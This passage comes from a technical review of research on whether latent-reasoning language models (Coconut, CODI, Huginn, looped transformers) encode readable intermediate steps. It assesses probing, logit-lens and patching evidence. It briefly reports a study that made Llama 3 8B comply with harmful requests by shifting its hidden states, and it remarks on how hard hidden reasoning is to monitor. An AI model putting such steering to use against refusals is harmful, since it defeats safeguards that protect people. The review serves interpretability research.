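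This procedure tests how a reading depends on the question, which is more than ordinary decoding does. It doesn't test whether the answer depends on the reading, because changing the question changes everything that follows. The swaps in the December experiment address whether the answer depends on the reading, but only for one model and one kind of problem.

CODI's results were similar on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but Coconut's share of verified solutions was up to 49 points lower on Llama, the larger model. The Llama version of Coconut seems to have made less use of its vectors, which is a simpler explanation than larger models encoding their steps in a less readable form. Its answers settled after 23% of its vectors, compared with 69% on GPT-2. It scored only 5.6 points higher than an answer-only Llama model, while the same gap on GPT-2 was 16.3 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama version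 also scored lower than a published result for the same method and model (35.7% compared with 45.3%), and its training used fewer passes over the data and one vector per step instead of two. Any of these differences could matter as much as size.

It is also unclear how far the positions follow a general rule. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the 2025 study *Scratchpad Thinking* found that CODI on GPT-2 alternates between vectors that gather numbers and vectors that calculate with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in that model but not in Coconut, and the two kinds of vector did not alternate regularly on Llama 3.2 1B. A monitoring tool that assumed a result at every second vector would fail on most of these models.

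### Interventions with little effect

Other studies have concluded that continuous thoughts are mostly placeholders. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used Coconut to train four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to produce five vectors. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and swapped the vectors between questions. In a parallel test, they swapped written steps.

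| Model | Own written steps (%) | Swapped written steps (%) | Own vectors (%) | Swapped vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping written steps greatly reduced accuracy, while swapping vectors barely affected it. Swapping vectors still changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, but the gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out.

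The choice of tasks limits what this experiment shows. The models learned to produce vectors on PrOntoQA, one of the two collections for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models don't need them. Nothing in that training would lead a model to store useful information about an MMLU question in its vectors. The experiment shows that vectors can be irrelevant to an answer, but it doesn't conflict with the evidence that CODI stores 8 and 16 after learning to solve arithmetic problems.

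Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 8B comply with harmful requests by shifting its hidden states along directions that a probe had found. Shifting the states at the written steps worked in 50% of cases, while shifting the vectors worked in 5%. But whether to refuse a request isn't an intermediate result of a logic puzzle, so there is little reason to expect a model to represent it in these vectors.

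In a third experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained with Coconut on questions whose correct option was C about 75% of the time. It then chose C in about 70% of its errors, compared with roughly 30% after normal training. The paper attributes the increase to Coconut, but the reported comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same biased questions without vectors, which might have learned the same shortcut.

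Two papers from June 2026 examine larger models and claim more for the vectors than their results support. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, trained Qwen3-8B to switch between writing text and reasoning in vectors within one solution. Their system, Switch, still writes about 1,700 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and scores 79.3%, close to the 80.6% of a model that reasons only in text.

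Yang and colleagues tested the vectors by changing what the model fed back to itself on problems where it had used vectors and answered correctly. Replacing every vector with zeros lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Leaving out the latent steps lowered it to 81.0%, and replacing each vector with a random one of the same length lowered it only to 90.5%. They conclude that the vectors perform computation specific to the problem.

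The random replacement suggests a weaker conclusion. A random vector contains no information about the problem, yet the model still answered correctly nine times out of ten. So most of the damage from zeros must come from giving the model an input unlike any it had learned to handle, not from losing an intermediate result. The percentages would also fit a sample of only 21 problems, with 7, 17 and 19 correct answers. If the sample was that small, the model got only two problems wrong with random vectors.

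A random replacement also doesn't erase everything the model computed. The vector comes from the last layer at one position, but later positions can still use attention to draw on that position's lower layers. Information about the problem could take this route even when the vector fed back is meaningless. To block both routes, an experimenter would have to replace the hidden states at every layer, as one version of the swap in the December study did.

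Yang and colleagues attribute the useful computation to a single transition, when the model enters the latent phase. At every vector, the logit lens gave the exit marker as the most likely token, with probability close to 1. The other leading tokens varied with the problem only at the first vector; for a trigonometry question, they included "inverse", "arc" and "angle". This is evidence about what the lens can decode, and words related to the problem are not intermediate results. The interventions changed all the vectors at once, so they can't show that the first matters more than the rest. Randomising only the first vector, and then only the later ones, would test directly whether it does.

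Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, applied Coconut and CODI to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map to convert a model's vectors into the hidden states at the ends of the corresponding written steps. The converted vectors were much closer in direction to those states than the unconverted ones were, which they take as evidence that the vectors encode the steps. But the comparison doesn't control for the question. The vectors and the written steps both depend on it, so the map could succeed just by identifying the question. Comparing this map with one trained on hidden states from the end of the question would show how much the vectors add.

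The interventions also had modest effects. Removing every vector changed only 10.7% of the answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. The abstract describes early vectors as critical causal hubs, but keeping the first one prevented less than a fifth of the changes. This gives little support to the idea that the first transition performs most of the computation, although the two studies used different training methods.

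Inserting the whole sequence of vectors from another problem changed 2.5% of the answers, whereas inserting written steps changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that the output moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. If this figure counts how often that answer became more likely, a random disturbance would probably produce a similar figure.

They got larger effects by editing an early vector in a direction chosen to favour the correct answer, which changed up to 24.1% of the answers. This shows that the model responds to changes in the vector, but not that the vector normally carries an intermediate result, because patching a dormant direction can also change an answer.

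### Did the written steps make the vectors readable?

The clearest successes come from small models that learned arithmetic from written equations, and this training may be why their vectors are readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this possibility for their own results. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly says that aligning CODI with its teacher encourages the vectors to inherit a stepwise structure.

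Neither method directly trains the model to put 8 in one vector and 16 in another. CODI compares the teacher and the student only at the colon before the answer, and Coconut's loss has no term for the vectors. But both methods make this arrangement easy to learn. Coconut's first vector has to lead into a written step that starts with 8. In CODI, the same weights learn to write 8 and 16 as the teacher and to reach the teacher's final state as the student, so reusing that sequence of calculations is a natural solution.

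The readings seem to follow the training data closely. CODI's data leave out the last step, and in the team problem the final answer was missing from its vectors. The final answer did appear in Coconut's vectors for Carmen's problem, and Coconut's data include the last step. The training solutions are also bare equations, many with results that fit into one token, which suits the logit lens unusually well.

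The vectors may also be readable because the model uses each one as an input. Its lower layers learned during pretraining to process the input vectors of tokens, so they can already use a vector that resembles the one for "8". Chang and colleagues report that latent reasoning was more effective in models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. In those models, a last hidden state that gives "8" a high score also tends to resemble the input vector of "8". CODI adds a small trained network between output and input, so this resemblance matters less there.

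Zhang, Tang and colleagues plotted Coconut vectors from Llama 3 8B in three dimensions and found that the vectors lay far from the model's token vectors. A three-dimensional plot can't rule out that they could still be decoded with the logit lens, but it fits with the researchers' finding that these vectors had little to do with the answers.

To test whether readability depends on training with written steps, researchers would need a model that learned to reason in vectors without them, for example during pretraining or by reinforcement learning from correct answers alone. Switch doesn't provide this test. Its last training phase was reinforcement learning, but it had already learned to use vectors by gradually replacing written text, and the latent steps in that phase ran without gradients, so the rewards shaped them only indirectly. Even when a model is trained on written steps, its intermediate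 results may not be readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study of polynomial problems in which CODI no longer encoded these results once the chain grew longer.

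## What happens to the readable steps when the chain gets longer?

The CODI model that stored 8 and 16 at fixed positions solved only three-step problems. To study longer chains, researchers need a task in which they can change the number of steps and know every intermediate result. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) uses such a task from *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024). Cabannes and colleagues had trained small transformers to write out each step.

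Each problem is a list of numbers from 1 to 49. The first number is the starting state, s₁ = x₁, and each further number updates it:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. The last state is the answer. For the list 6, 9, 4, the steps are

- s₁ = 6
- s₂ = 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5
- s₃ = 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

This is a two-hop problem with the intermediate result 5 and the answer 21. A list of n + 1 numbers needs n hops.

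Liang and Pan built a small GPT-2-style model with three layers and two attention heads per layer. Using CODI, they trained it both to write out the states and to answer after six vectors. The vectors sit between a start marker and an end marker, followed by an answer marker where the model gives its result.

### Readouts and interventions on two hops

The logit lens gave the intermediate result, s₂, an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six vectors, and linear probes recovered it almost perfectly from the start marker onwards, compared with 2% by chance. The probes were probably not calculating s₂ themselves, because a linear probe with access only to 6 and 9 could not, in general, work out the remainder of their product. The probes could not recover the last number, x₃, from the vectors, but they could recover it at the end marker and the answer marker.

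Liang and Pan then ran three interventions. In the first, they doubled x₂. In the example, this changes x₂ from 9 to 18, the intermediate result to 9, and the answer from 21 to 37. They then restored the original hidden state at one site at a time and checked whether the answer returned to 21.

For the second, they swapped states between problems with the same last number but different intermediate results. Replacing the state for 5 with one for 8 should change the answer to 8 × 4 + 1 = 33. For the third, they blocked the answer marker's attention to all but one of the markers and vectors before it.

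| Position | Answers recovered by restoring the state (%) | Answers that switched as predicted after a swap (%) | Accuracy with attention to this position alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 100 | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Vector 1 | about 80 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Vector 2 | about 70 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Vector 3 | 0 | – | 94 |
| Vector 4 | 0 | – | 80 |
| Vector 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Vector 6 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

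The start marker has the largest effect in the first two tests, but the answer marker gets almost nothing from it directly, so the start marker must influence the answer through the vectors. When Liang and Pan blocked all of these positions, accuracy fell to 3.8%, so the answer marker can't redo the calculation on its own, even though it could still attend to the numbers in the prompt.

The model handles the last number, x₃, differently from the earlier ones. After Liang and Pan corrupted x₃, restoring states at the vectors recovered none of the answers, but restoring the answer marker's state after the second layer recovered all of them. The model seems to have computed 5 by the time it reaches the early vectors, and to multiply it by 4 only at the end.

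### Could redundant copies explain the disagreement?

The two tests differ most on vectors 3 and 4. Restoring either one in the patching test has no effect, but in the attention test either one alone is enough for most of the model's accuracy. Liang and Pan conclude from the patching results that six vectors are more than this task needs, and from the attention test that s₂ reaches the answer marker through the early and middle vectors. They don't explain why the results differ.

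Redundant copies may explain this, although that is an inference from the paper's figures. When an experimenter restores vector 3 in the corrupted run, vectors 1 and 2 still hold the wrong value, 9. The answer marker then receives both 5 and 9, and the model can answer 9. When the experimenter blocks attention in a clean run, the other copies are absent, so the marker receives nothing that conflicts with the 5 at vector 3. In the earlier example with two copies, a corrupted copy was only missing, whereas here it supplies a wrong value alongside the correct one. Restoring vector 1 works better because the model feeds that vector's output into the next vector, which can correct the later copies too.

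The model may also use the copies unequally. The answer marker might normally attend mainly to vectors 1 and 2, and to vector 3 only when the others are blocked. The attention test therefore shows what a vector can supply, which may be more than it usually supplies. Information could also still pass through the position's other layers after each patch, as it could with the random vectors in Switch. An experimenter could test the redundancy directly by restoring vectors 3 to 6 together at every layer.

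Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, ran a similar experiment on a different CODI model, based on GPT-2. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. They replaced the values that attention takes from the last few positions with values from a problem in which Alice keeps 11 red balls. If the red count carries over, the answer should become 11 + 8 = 19. Replacing the values from only the last position produced the predicted answer in 20.3% of cases, no better than guessing among the four candidate answers. Replacing those from the last three or more positions produced it in at least 98.4%.

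This is consistent with unchanged copies overriding a single changed one. It would also fit a model that stores only part of a value at each of several positions. The attention test is evidence against the second explanation in Liang and Pan's model, because one vector was enough there.

The location also varied between models. Ding and colleagues trained three new CODI models, in which replacing only the material from the latent positions worked in 21% to 43% of cases, replacing only the material from the prompt worked in 14% to 43%, and replacing both worked in 87% to 91%. In models with 8 billion parameters, replacing the prompt material alone was enough, and replacing the latent material had no effect. Finding where one CODI model keeps its intermediate results may therefore not show where another keeps them, even when both answer correctly.

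### From three hops to thirty-one

With a fourth number, the example list becomes 6, 9, 4, 3. The intermediate results are 5 and 21, and the answer is 21 × 3 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14. On three-hop problems, the logit lens showed the first intermediate result in the early vectors and the second near the end marker. Patching showed the same order. When Liang and Pan corrupted either of the first two numbers, restoring early vectors recovered many answers. When they corrupted the third, restoring the end marker worked best.

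The model therefore doesn't spread its two steps evenly over six vectors. The pattern also varied between training runs, with both intermediate results readable in most models but only the second in some.

From four hops on, most intermediate results disappeared from the readouts. Liang and Pan tested problems with 4, 5, 7, 9 and 31 hops and searched the positions of the input numbers as well as the vectors. They could reliably read only the last intermediate result, though they could sometimes read the last two. In a five-hop problem, s₄ appeared in the early vectors and s₅ in the late ones, but s₂ and s₃ did not appear.

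When Liang and Pan corrupted an early number, they could recover some answers by restoring particular vectors, though fewer than when they corrupted a later number. So information about the start of the list was reaching these vectors in some form, even where the readouts found no early state.

On 31-hop problems, the model still represented mainly the last one or two intermediate results when the researchers varied the number of vectors from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from 2 to 7. This counts against the first explanation they suggested, that the model may have too few vectors for a long chain.

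Training on written steps mattered more. The late intermediate results remained readable when the model was trained without aligning its states with those of its written solutions. When the model was also no longer trained to write solutions, these results were no longer readable. This supports the suspicion that training on written steps makes a CODI model's vectors readable, but also shows that such training doesn't guarantee a readable state for every step.

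### When a calculation can forget its past

Liang and Pan's main explanation is that the task lets the model discard information about earlier steps. Suppose the next number in the list is 10. The states 3, 8 and 13 then lead to 31, 81 and 131, which all leave a remainder of 31 when divided by 50. Multiplying by 10 keeps only the state's remainder modulo 5, so ten different states give the same result and no later step can separate them.

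Multiplying by x merges states in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus. If d is 1, every state leads to a different result, so no information is lost. Modulo 50, the task uses the multipliers 1 to 49, of which 20 preserve all information and 29 lose some. Modulo a prime such as 41, every multiplier except 0 preserves all information.

These losses accumulate. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and later by 5 erases the original state, because 10 × 5 = 50. In a 31-hop problem with this modulus, the first number has no effect on the answer about 99% of the time. A model can therefore often answer correctly from the last part of the list, so training does little to make it keep the early states.

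This argument is much weaker for a chain of four hops. The answer then depends on s₂ multiplied by the last three numbers, and multiplying by them erases s₂ completely in only about 11% of problems. In the other 89%, the model needs some information about s₂. Compressibility could explain why the model keeps less than the full value, but not why it would keep nothing.

Liang and Pan tested the explanation by changing the modulus. They trained models on lists of up to 32 numbers and measured accuracy over all lengths. The table also shows the share of multipliers that lose information and, for a very long list, the average number of final inputs that are enough to determine the answer, regardless of the earlier inputs.

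| Modulus | Multipliers that lose information (%) | Final inputs that fix the answer | CODI (%) | Answer only (%) | Written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 66 | 6.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 | 100 |
| 45 | 45 | 7.8 | 67.1 | 39.9 | 100 |
| 42 | 71 | 9.1 | 66.4 | 35.7 | 100 |
| 50 | 59 | 10.4 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 100 |
| 44 | 53 | 14.8 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 97.3 |
| 49 | 13 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 100 |
| 46 | 51 | 45.1 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 93.6 |
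| 41 (prime) | 0 | No number is enough | 8.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 43 (prime) | 0 | No number is enough | 8.6 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
| 47 (prime) | 0 | No number is enough | 8.3 | 2.1 | 90.9 |

The number of final inputs needed to determine the answer predicts CODI's accuracy better than the share of multipliers that lose information, which Liang and Pan emphasise. It ranks all seven composite moduli in the same order as CODI's accuracy. The shares for 45 and 46 are similar, yet CODI scored 67.1% modulo 45 and 16.7% modulo 46. Modulo 46, most multipliers that lose information lose only whether the state is odd or even, and the rest of the state's information survives until the list contains 23.

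It also ranks them in the same order as the accuracy of the answer-only model, which has no vectors. Forgetting therefore makes the task easier for both models. The accuracy figures support the claim that compressible problems are easier, but they are not evidence that CODI uses its vectors to compress the list.

A model can also score quite well without following long chains. Suppose the test contains equally many lists of each length, and a model makes the best guess it can from only the last four numbers of each list. Modulo 50, it would get roughly 42% right, or about 50% if it used the last five. CODI got 44%. This doesn't prove that CODI ignores earlier numbers, but its accuracy is no reason to expect a readable chain of 30 intermediate results.

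Modulo 41, Liang and Pan found that even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. The simplest explanation is that the model had not learned the task. If it solved every list of one or two numbers and guessed on the rest, it would score

(2 + 30/41) / 32 ≈ 8.5%,

and CODI scored 8.7%. A list of two numbers takes only one hop and has no intermediate result. The model that wrote out its steps scored 100%, so the task was learnable. It scored only 28.7% modulo 43, however, which suggests that training sometimes failed for reasons other than compressibility.

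### The same test without arithmetic

To check that the pattern doesn't depend on modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan built a second task with 50 states and eight fixed functions, each a table that sends every state to a next state. A problem gives a starting state and a list of functions to apply. Some functions are reversible, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state, while the others merge states. They could control how much information the task loses by changing the share of reversible functions.

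On chains of two to four hops, the intermediate states were readable even when all eight functions were reversible. On chains of seven and nine hops, the last intermediate state remained readable if some functions merged states, but not if all were reversible. Interventions on two- and three-hop problems showed the same two routes as before. The vectors carried the intermediate state, while the last function went directly to the answer marker.

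The five-hop results complicate the explanation that compression simply lets a model skip early steps. All the intermediate states were readable when every function merged states, only the late ones when the functions were mixed, and none when every function was reversible. If the explanation were right, the task with the most compression should show the fewest early steps. Liang and Pan instead describe a balance between the model's capacity and the task's difficulty, in which losing information can make a complete chain easy enough to follow. That is plausible, but it means compressibility alone doesn't predict whether early steps will be readable.

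The readout may also be easier when functions merge states. If a function has only three possible outputs, a readout that identifies only the function can still predict its output correctly at least a third of the time. A baseline that predicts each state from the function's name alone would show how much of the chain is readable for this reason.

### Three explanations for a missing intermediate result

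When s₂ can't be read in a longer chain, the readout may have failed, the model may have kept only part of the value, or it may never have computed s₂ as a separate step.

A readout can miss the 5 because the model stores it in a format the readout can't decode or at a site that wasn't examined. Averaging can also hide it. Liang and Pan averaged logit lens probabilities over layers, so a probability of 0.8 at one of three layers and zero at the other two would appear as 0.27. Interventions can help find such a state. A site that holds s₂ should matter when the first two numbers change but not when later ones do, and moving its state to another problem should produce a predictable new answer. Even if a site passes both tests, it might hold 6 and 9 separately, and the model might multiply them later.

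If the model has compressed the value, part of it should remain readable. When the list continues with 10, the model needs only the remainder of s₂ modulo 5. It could discard the rest immediately, because the prompt contains the whole list before the first vector. Liang and Pan's probes chose among all 50 values, so even a perfect readout of the remainder would leave ten candidates and an accuracy of about 10%, which could look like a near failure. A probe for the remainder would succeed, and it should outperform the full-value probe mainly on lists whose later numbers make the rest of the value irrelevant. That dependence on the later numbers would be much better evidence of compression than a failure to recover the full value.

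The model may also skip the intermediate result altogether. In the first example, it could combine the last two updates before applying them to the starting state:

(s × 9 + 1) × 4 + 1 = 36s + 5.

With s = 6, this gives 221, which leaves 21. The answer is correct, but the model never needed the intermediate value 5. A researcher would test for this method by looking for the combined multiplier 36 and the constant 5 in problems with different starting numbers. In Liang and Pan's two-hop model, the vectors held s₂ and carried no usable information about x₃, which is evidence against this method in that model. A model might also ignore the start of a long list. A researcher could detect this without access to hidden states by changing an early number that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

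Being able to read every intermediate state doesn't establish that the model computed each one from the last. Liang and Pan trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on five-hop problems without written steps or vectors. Using the logit lens, they could read each intermediate result at the position of the next number in the list. Three layers are too few for one update per layer, so the model probably combined several updates or calculated some states separately. Cabannes and colleagues point out that a transformer can compute every state from scratch without more layers. In a five-layer version of Liang and Pan's model, the intermediate results were hardly readable.

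Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, show how to distinguish these methods by predicting what each would look like when measured. They trained models to track the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. By layer 3, a model that applies one rearrangement per layer should have reached the third state, while a model that combines rearrangements by doubling, as in the letter task of Sanford and colleagues, should have reached about the eighth. Patching should also show a different pattern for each method.

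Li and colleagues found that models of several sizes and designs combined rearrangements in increasingly large groups, sometimes after using a shortcut to rule out half of the possible results. They found no evidence that the models simulated the steps one at a time. Rearrangements are reversible, so they lose no information, and the kind of compression Liang and Pan describe can't explain why these models skipped the individual steps.

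## Do repeated layers correspond to reasoning steps?

In a recurrent-depth model, each repetition of the shared layers could in principle carry out one step of a calculation. Much of the research on this idea concerns Huginn-3.5B, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced. Huginn has two input layers, four layers that it repeats r times, and two output layers, called the coda. A hidden state therefore passes through

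2 + 4r + 2

layers, which makes 68 when r is 16. (Papers on Huginn call each of these layers a block.) Let R1 to R4 be the repeated layers, e the output of the input layers, and sᵢ the state after repetition i. Then

sᵢ = R4(R3(R2(R1(e, sᵢ₋₁)))),

and s₀ is random noise. R1 thus receives the encoded question again in every repetition, along with the result of the previous one.

In the problem (9 + 8) × 2, the multiplication needs the result of the addition. If the four layers can perform one calculation and leave the result in a form that R1 can use, one repetition could produce 17 and the next could produce 34. The model would have to learn each skill only once, because every repetition uses the same weights.

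The architecture allows each repetition of the layers to correspond to one reasoning step, but doesn't require it. One repetition of four layers could perform several dependent steps, and a single step could take several repetitions.

### Two lenses that disagree

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for reasoning steps in Huginn using 2,000 arithmetic questions like the one above. The prompt contained four solved examples and an instruction to return only the answer. They ran Huginn for 16 repetitions and read the hidden state at the last position after every layer.

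They used the logit lens and a variant called the coda lens, which first passes the state through the two output layers, C:

p = softmax(U · norm(C(norm(h)))).

The coda lens decodes a hidden state with Huginn's output layers, which Huginn itself uses to turn its last repeated state into an answer. But these layers normally receive states only from R4, and they can process a state further, so the coda lens may add information, as a Patchscope can.

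The table shows the top five tokens for one question at repetition 16.

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held across 100 questions. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens after R1, R2 and R3 were numbers, but almost none were after R4. With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens after R4 were numbers, and almost none were after R1 or R2. In the published examples, neither lens returned numbers at the first repetition. The logit lens mostly returned formatting marks, and after R4 it returned words such as "heavier" and "colleges".

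A plot of the answer's rank against depth therefore zigzags every four layers, and the zigzag reverses when the lens changes. After R4, the logit lens alone would show no sign of arithmetic, even though the coda lens decodes the same states as digits. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output has to suit both R1 and the output layers.

Even this pattern may not hold for other text. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, also applied the logit lens to Huginn, but they used chat prompts and measured the probability the lens gave to the token the model produced next. In each repetition, this probability was highest after R4, the layer where Lu and colleagues got nonsense. The different prompts and measures may explain the conflict.

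### Does the intermediate value come first?

To test the order of the steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, for example, these are 6 and 7. They tracked each digit's rank among all tokens, using the logit lens after R3 and the coda lens after R4. If Huginn calculates in order, 6 should rise to the top first and 7 should follow some repetitions later.

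On average, both digits rose quickly in rank in the early repetitions, with the final result ahead of the intermediate one. Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning. However, they report that the two ranks crossed near repetition six in most questions, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the final result was consistently ahead. They suggest that the model may be using the intermediate result to re-evaluate the final one. But if the intermediate result was ahead before the crossing, the two results appeared in the order they were looking for.

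The baseline was also weak. Lu and colleagues compared the two digits with the word "the", but once a model is predicting a number, all digits tend to rise together. In the table above, the coda lens returned five different digits after R4. A rising 6 may therefore show only that Huginn was predicting some digit. An unrelated digit would have been a better comparison.

Averaging can also hide an order that is present in every problem. Suppose a model finds the intermediate value at repetition 2 in problem A and at repetition 4 in problem B. In both problems, it finds the answer one repetition later, and the intermediate value fades after the model uses it. The table gives invented ranks, where 1 is the top.

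| Repetition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intermediate value | 60 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A: answer | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: intermediate value | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| B: answer | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Average: intermediate value | 60 | 31 | 60 | 31 | 60 |
| Average: answer | 30 | 30 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 1 |

In both problems, the intermediate value ranks far above the answer just before the answer reaches rank 1. But when the ranks are averaged across the two problems, the answer ranks higher at every repetition. A researcher could recover the order in which the two values appear by aligning the problems at the repetition where the answer first ranks 1. One repetition earlier, the intermediate value has an average rank of 2 and the answer has an average rank of 30.

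Huginn may not behave like this example. The 67 questions all have the same form, so the model may take about the same time on each, and averaging would then hide little.

A more serious limitation is that Huginn is bad at these tasks. It answered only 19% of the arithmetic questions correctly, so some of the 67 correct answers may have been lucky guesses that involved no intermediate steps. On GSM8K, its accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.11% (41 of 1,319 problems) with 4 repetitions to 4.93% (65 problems) with 32, and did not rise further with up to 256. With written reasoning and 64 repetitions, it scored 24.87%, or 38.13% under more lenient marking.

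There may therefore have been few internal steps to find, and the result is limited evidence about looped models that can solve such problems. Lu and colleagues also made no interventions. They say subtler or more distributed reasoning remains possible and recommend activation patching as a next step.

### Repetitions that settle down

If every repetition performed a new step, the hidden states should keep changing for as long as there are steps left. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) measured how far each layer's state was from its value after 128 repetitions, using 256 GSM8K problems. This distance shrank quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae. The state after R1 settled at one value, the state after R2 at another, and so on, so the model ended up repeating the same cycle. The states kept drifting only in Ouro, which repeats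 its entire stack of layers.

A fixed point is a value that a repeated computation leaves unchanged. Each layer in the cycle has its own, because if R4 gives the same output in two successive repetitions, R1 receives the same input after each, so the outputs of R1, R2 and R3 also stay the same. The values after R3 and R4 can still be very different, which makes it less surprising that a lens can work on one and fail on the other.

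Once the hidden states have settled, more repetitions can't add reasoning steps, but the earlier ones might have. Blayney and colleagues found that probes on Huginn's hidden states got better at answering multiple-choice questions for about ten repetitions and then levelled off. During those repetitions, the model could have been carrying out successive steps or improving one estimate, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

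*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* describes states that "orbit" instead of settling when a prompt requires numerical reasoning, as Lu and colleagues' prompts did. Blayney and colleagues report that such behaviour is rare and that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point.

They also found that one repetition often resembles a full pass through an ordinary model. In Ouro, for example, attention spreads over the text in a pattern much like that of the Llama models, and the pattern restarts with each repetition. Huginn's attention also repeats a pattern, but not one that matches any ordinary model they know of.

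Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, saw similar settling in a model the size of GPT-2 with three separately repeated groups of layers. Within a group, the changes to the hidden state became small after five to ten repetitions, while the state moved much further between one group and the next. They interpret the repetitions as fine adjustments. Successive changes still shared much of their direction late in training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.65 (angles of roughly 50 to 60 degrees), although they describe these changes as increasingly orthogonal.

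A repetition of a layer can perform a reasoning step even if it changes the hidden state only slightly. The hidden state holds much more information than the value being computed, so replacing 17 with 34 might change it very little. To find out whether a repetition performs a step, a researcher has to know what the step should produce.

### Looped models with known steps

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a task in which every intermediate result is known. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asks which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. Training never showed the models the nodes in between. The researchers used linear probes to find where each node became decodable in eight-hop questions.

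| Repeated layers | Repetitions | Progress through the eight hops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per repetition in two of three models, which finished by repetition 12 |
| 4 | 8 | Roughly one hop per repetition, but two repetitions for the first hop and later two hops in one repetition |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per repetition, finishing in the fourth |

The third model with two repeated layers had the answer by repetition 10, although the second to seventh nodes never became decodable.

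Repeating layers seems to encourage a model to work through the hops in order. In an ordinary 32-layer model that learned the same task, no node beyond the start was decodable in the first 25 layers on four-hop questions. The three intermediate nodes and the answer then all became decodable between layers 26 and 30. But the looped models fitted the hops into the repetitions available during training, rather than always completing one hop per repetition.

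*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this rate in a related task. A looped model trained on sequences of n items with T repetitions resolves about n/T items per repetition. For example, with 16 items and 8 repetitions, it should resolve two items per repetition.

Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether their model used the decodable nodes. They copied states into the original run from a question about the same cycle with a different starting node. In two of three models with four repeated layers, copying the states after repetition 2 or later always switched the answer to that of the other question. In the third, this happened only after repetition 6.

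If the copied state held only the current node, a model should also be able to continue from that node along a different cycle. This worked in only one of five models. The states may contain other information, such as the route ahead, or they may not work properly in a new context.

### One fact over many repetitions, several hops in one

Looking up a stored fact differs from following links in a prompt. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained models to memorise invented biographies and used tuned lenses to see when facts such as a person's birth city became readable. The table shows how many repetitions it took for the amount of readable information to reach 95% of its final level.

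| People memorised | Model with 4 repetitions | Model with 8 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Each of these questions needs only one lookup, so the number of repetitions isn't a measure of reasoning steps. The same lookup took almost twice as many repetitions when the model had twice as many available. When Massoli and colleagues trained models to give the answer after every repetition, with a separate readout for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first repetition. Retrieval was therefore slow in the other models because of how they had trained them.

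Massoli and colleagues then studied multi-hop questions using models released with *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). That paper reports that extra repetitions let such models follow longer chains than they saw in training, but too many make their predictions worse. Massoli and colleagues found that the bridge entities became decodable in the order of the chain. One model answered ten-hop questions in six repetitions, so it was not limited to one hop per repetition.

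For this model, they ran a precise exchange test. They found the furthest entity that the probes could decode with confidence, and at that entity's position they replaced part of the state h with the corresponding part from another question:

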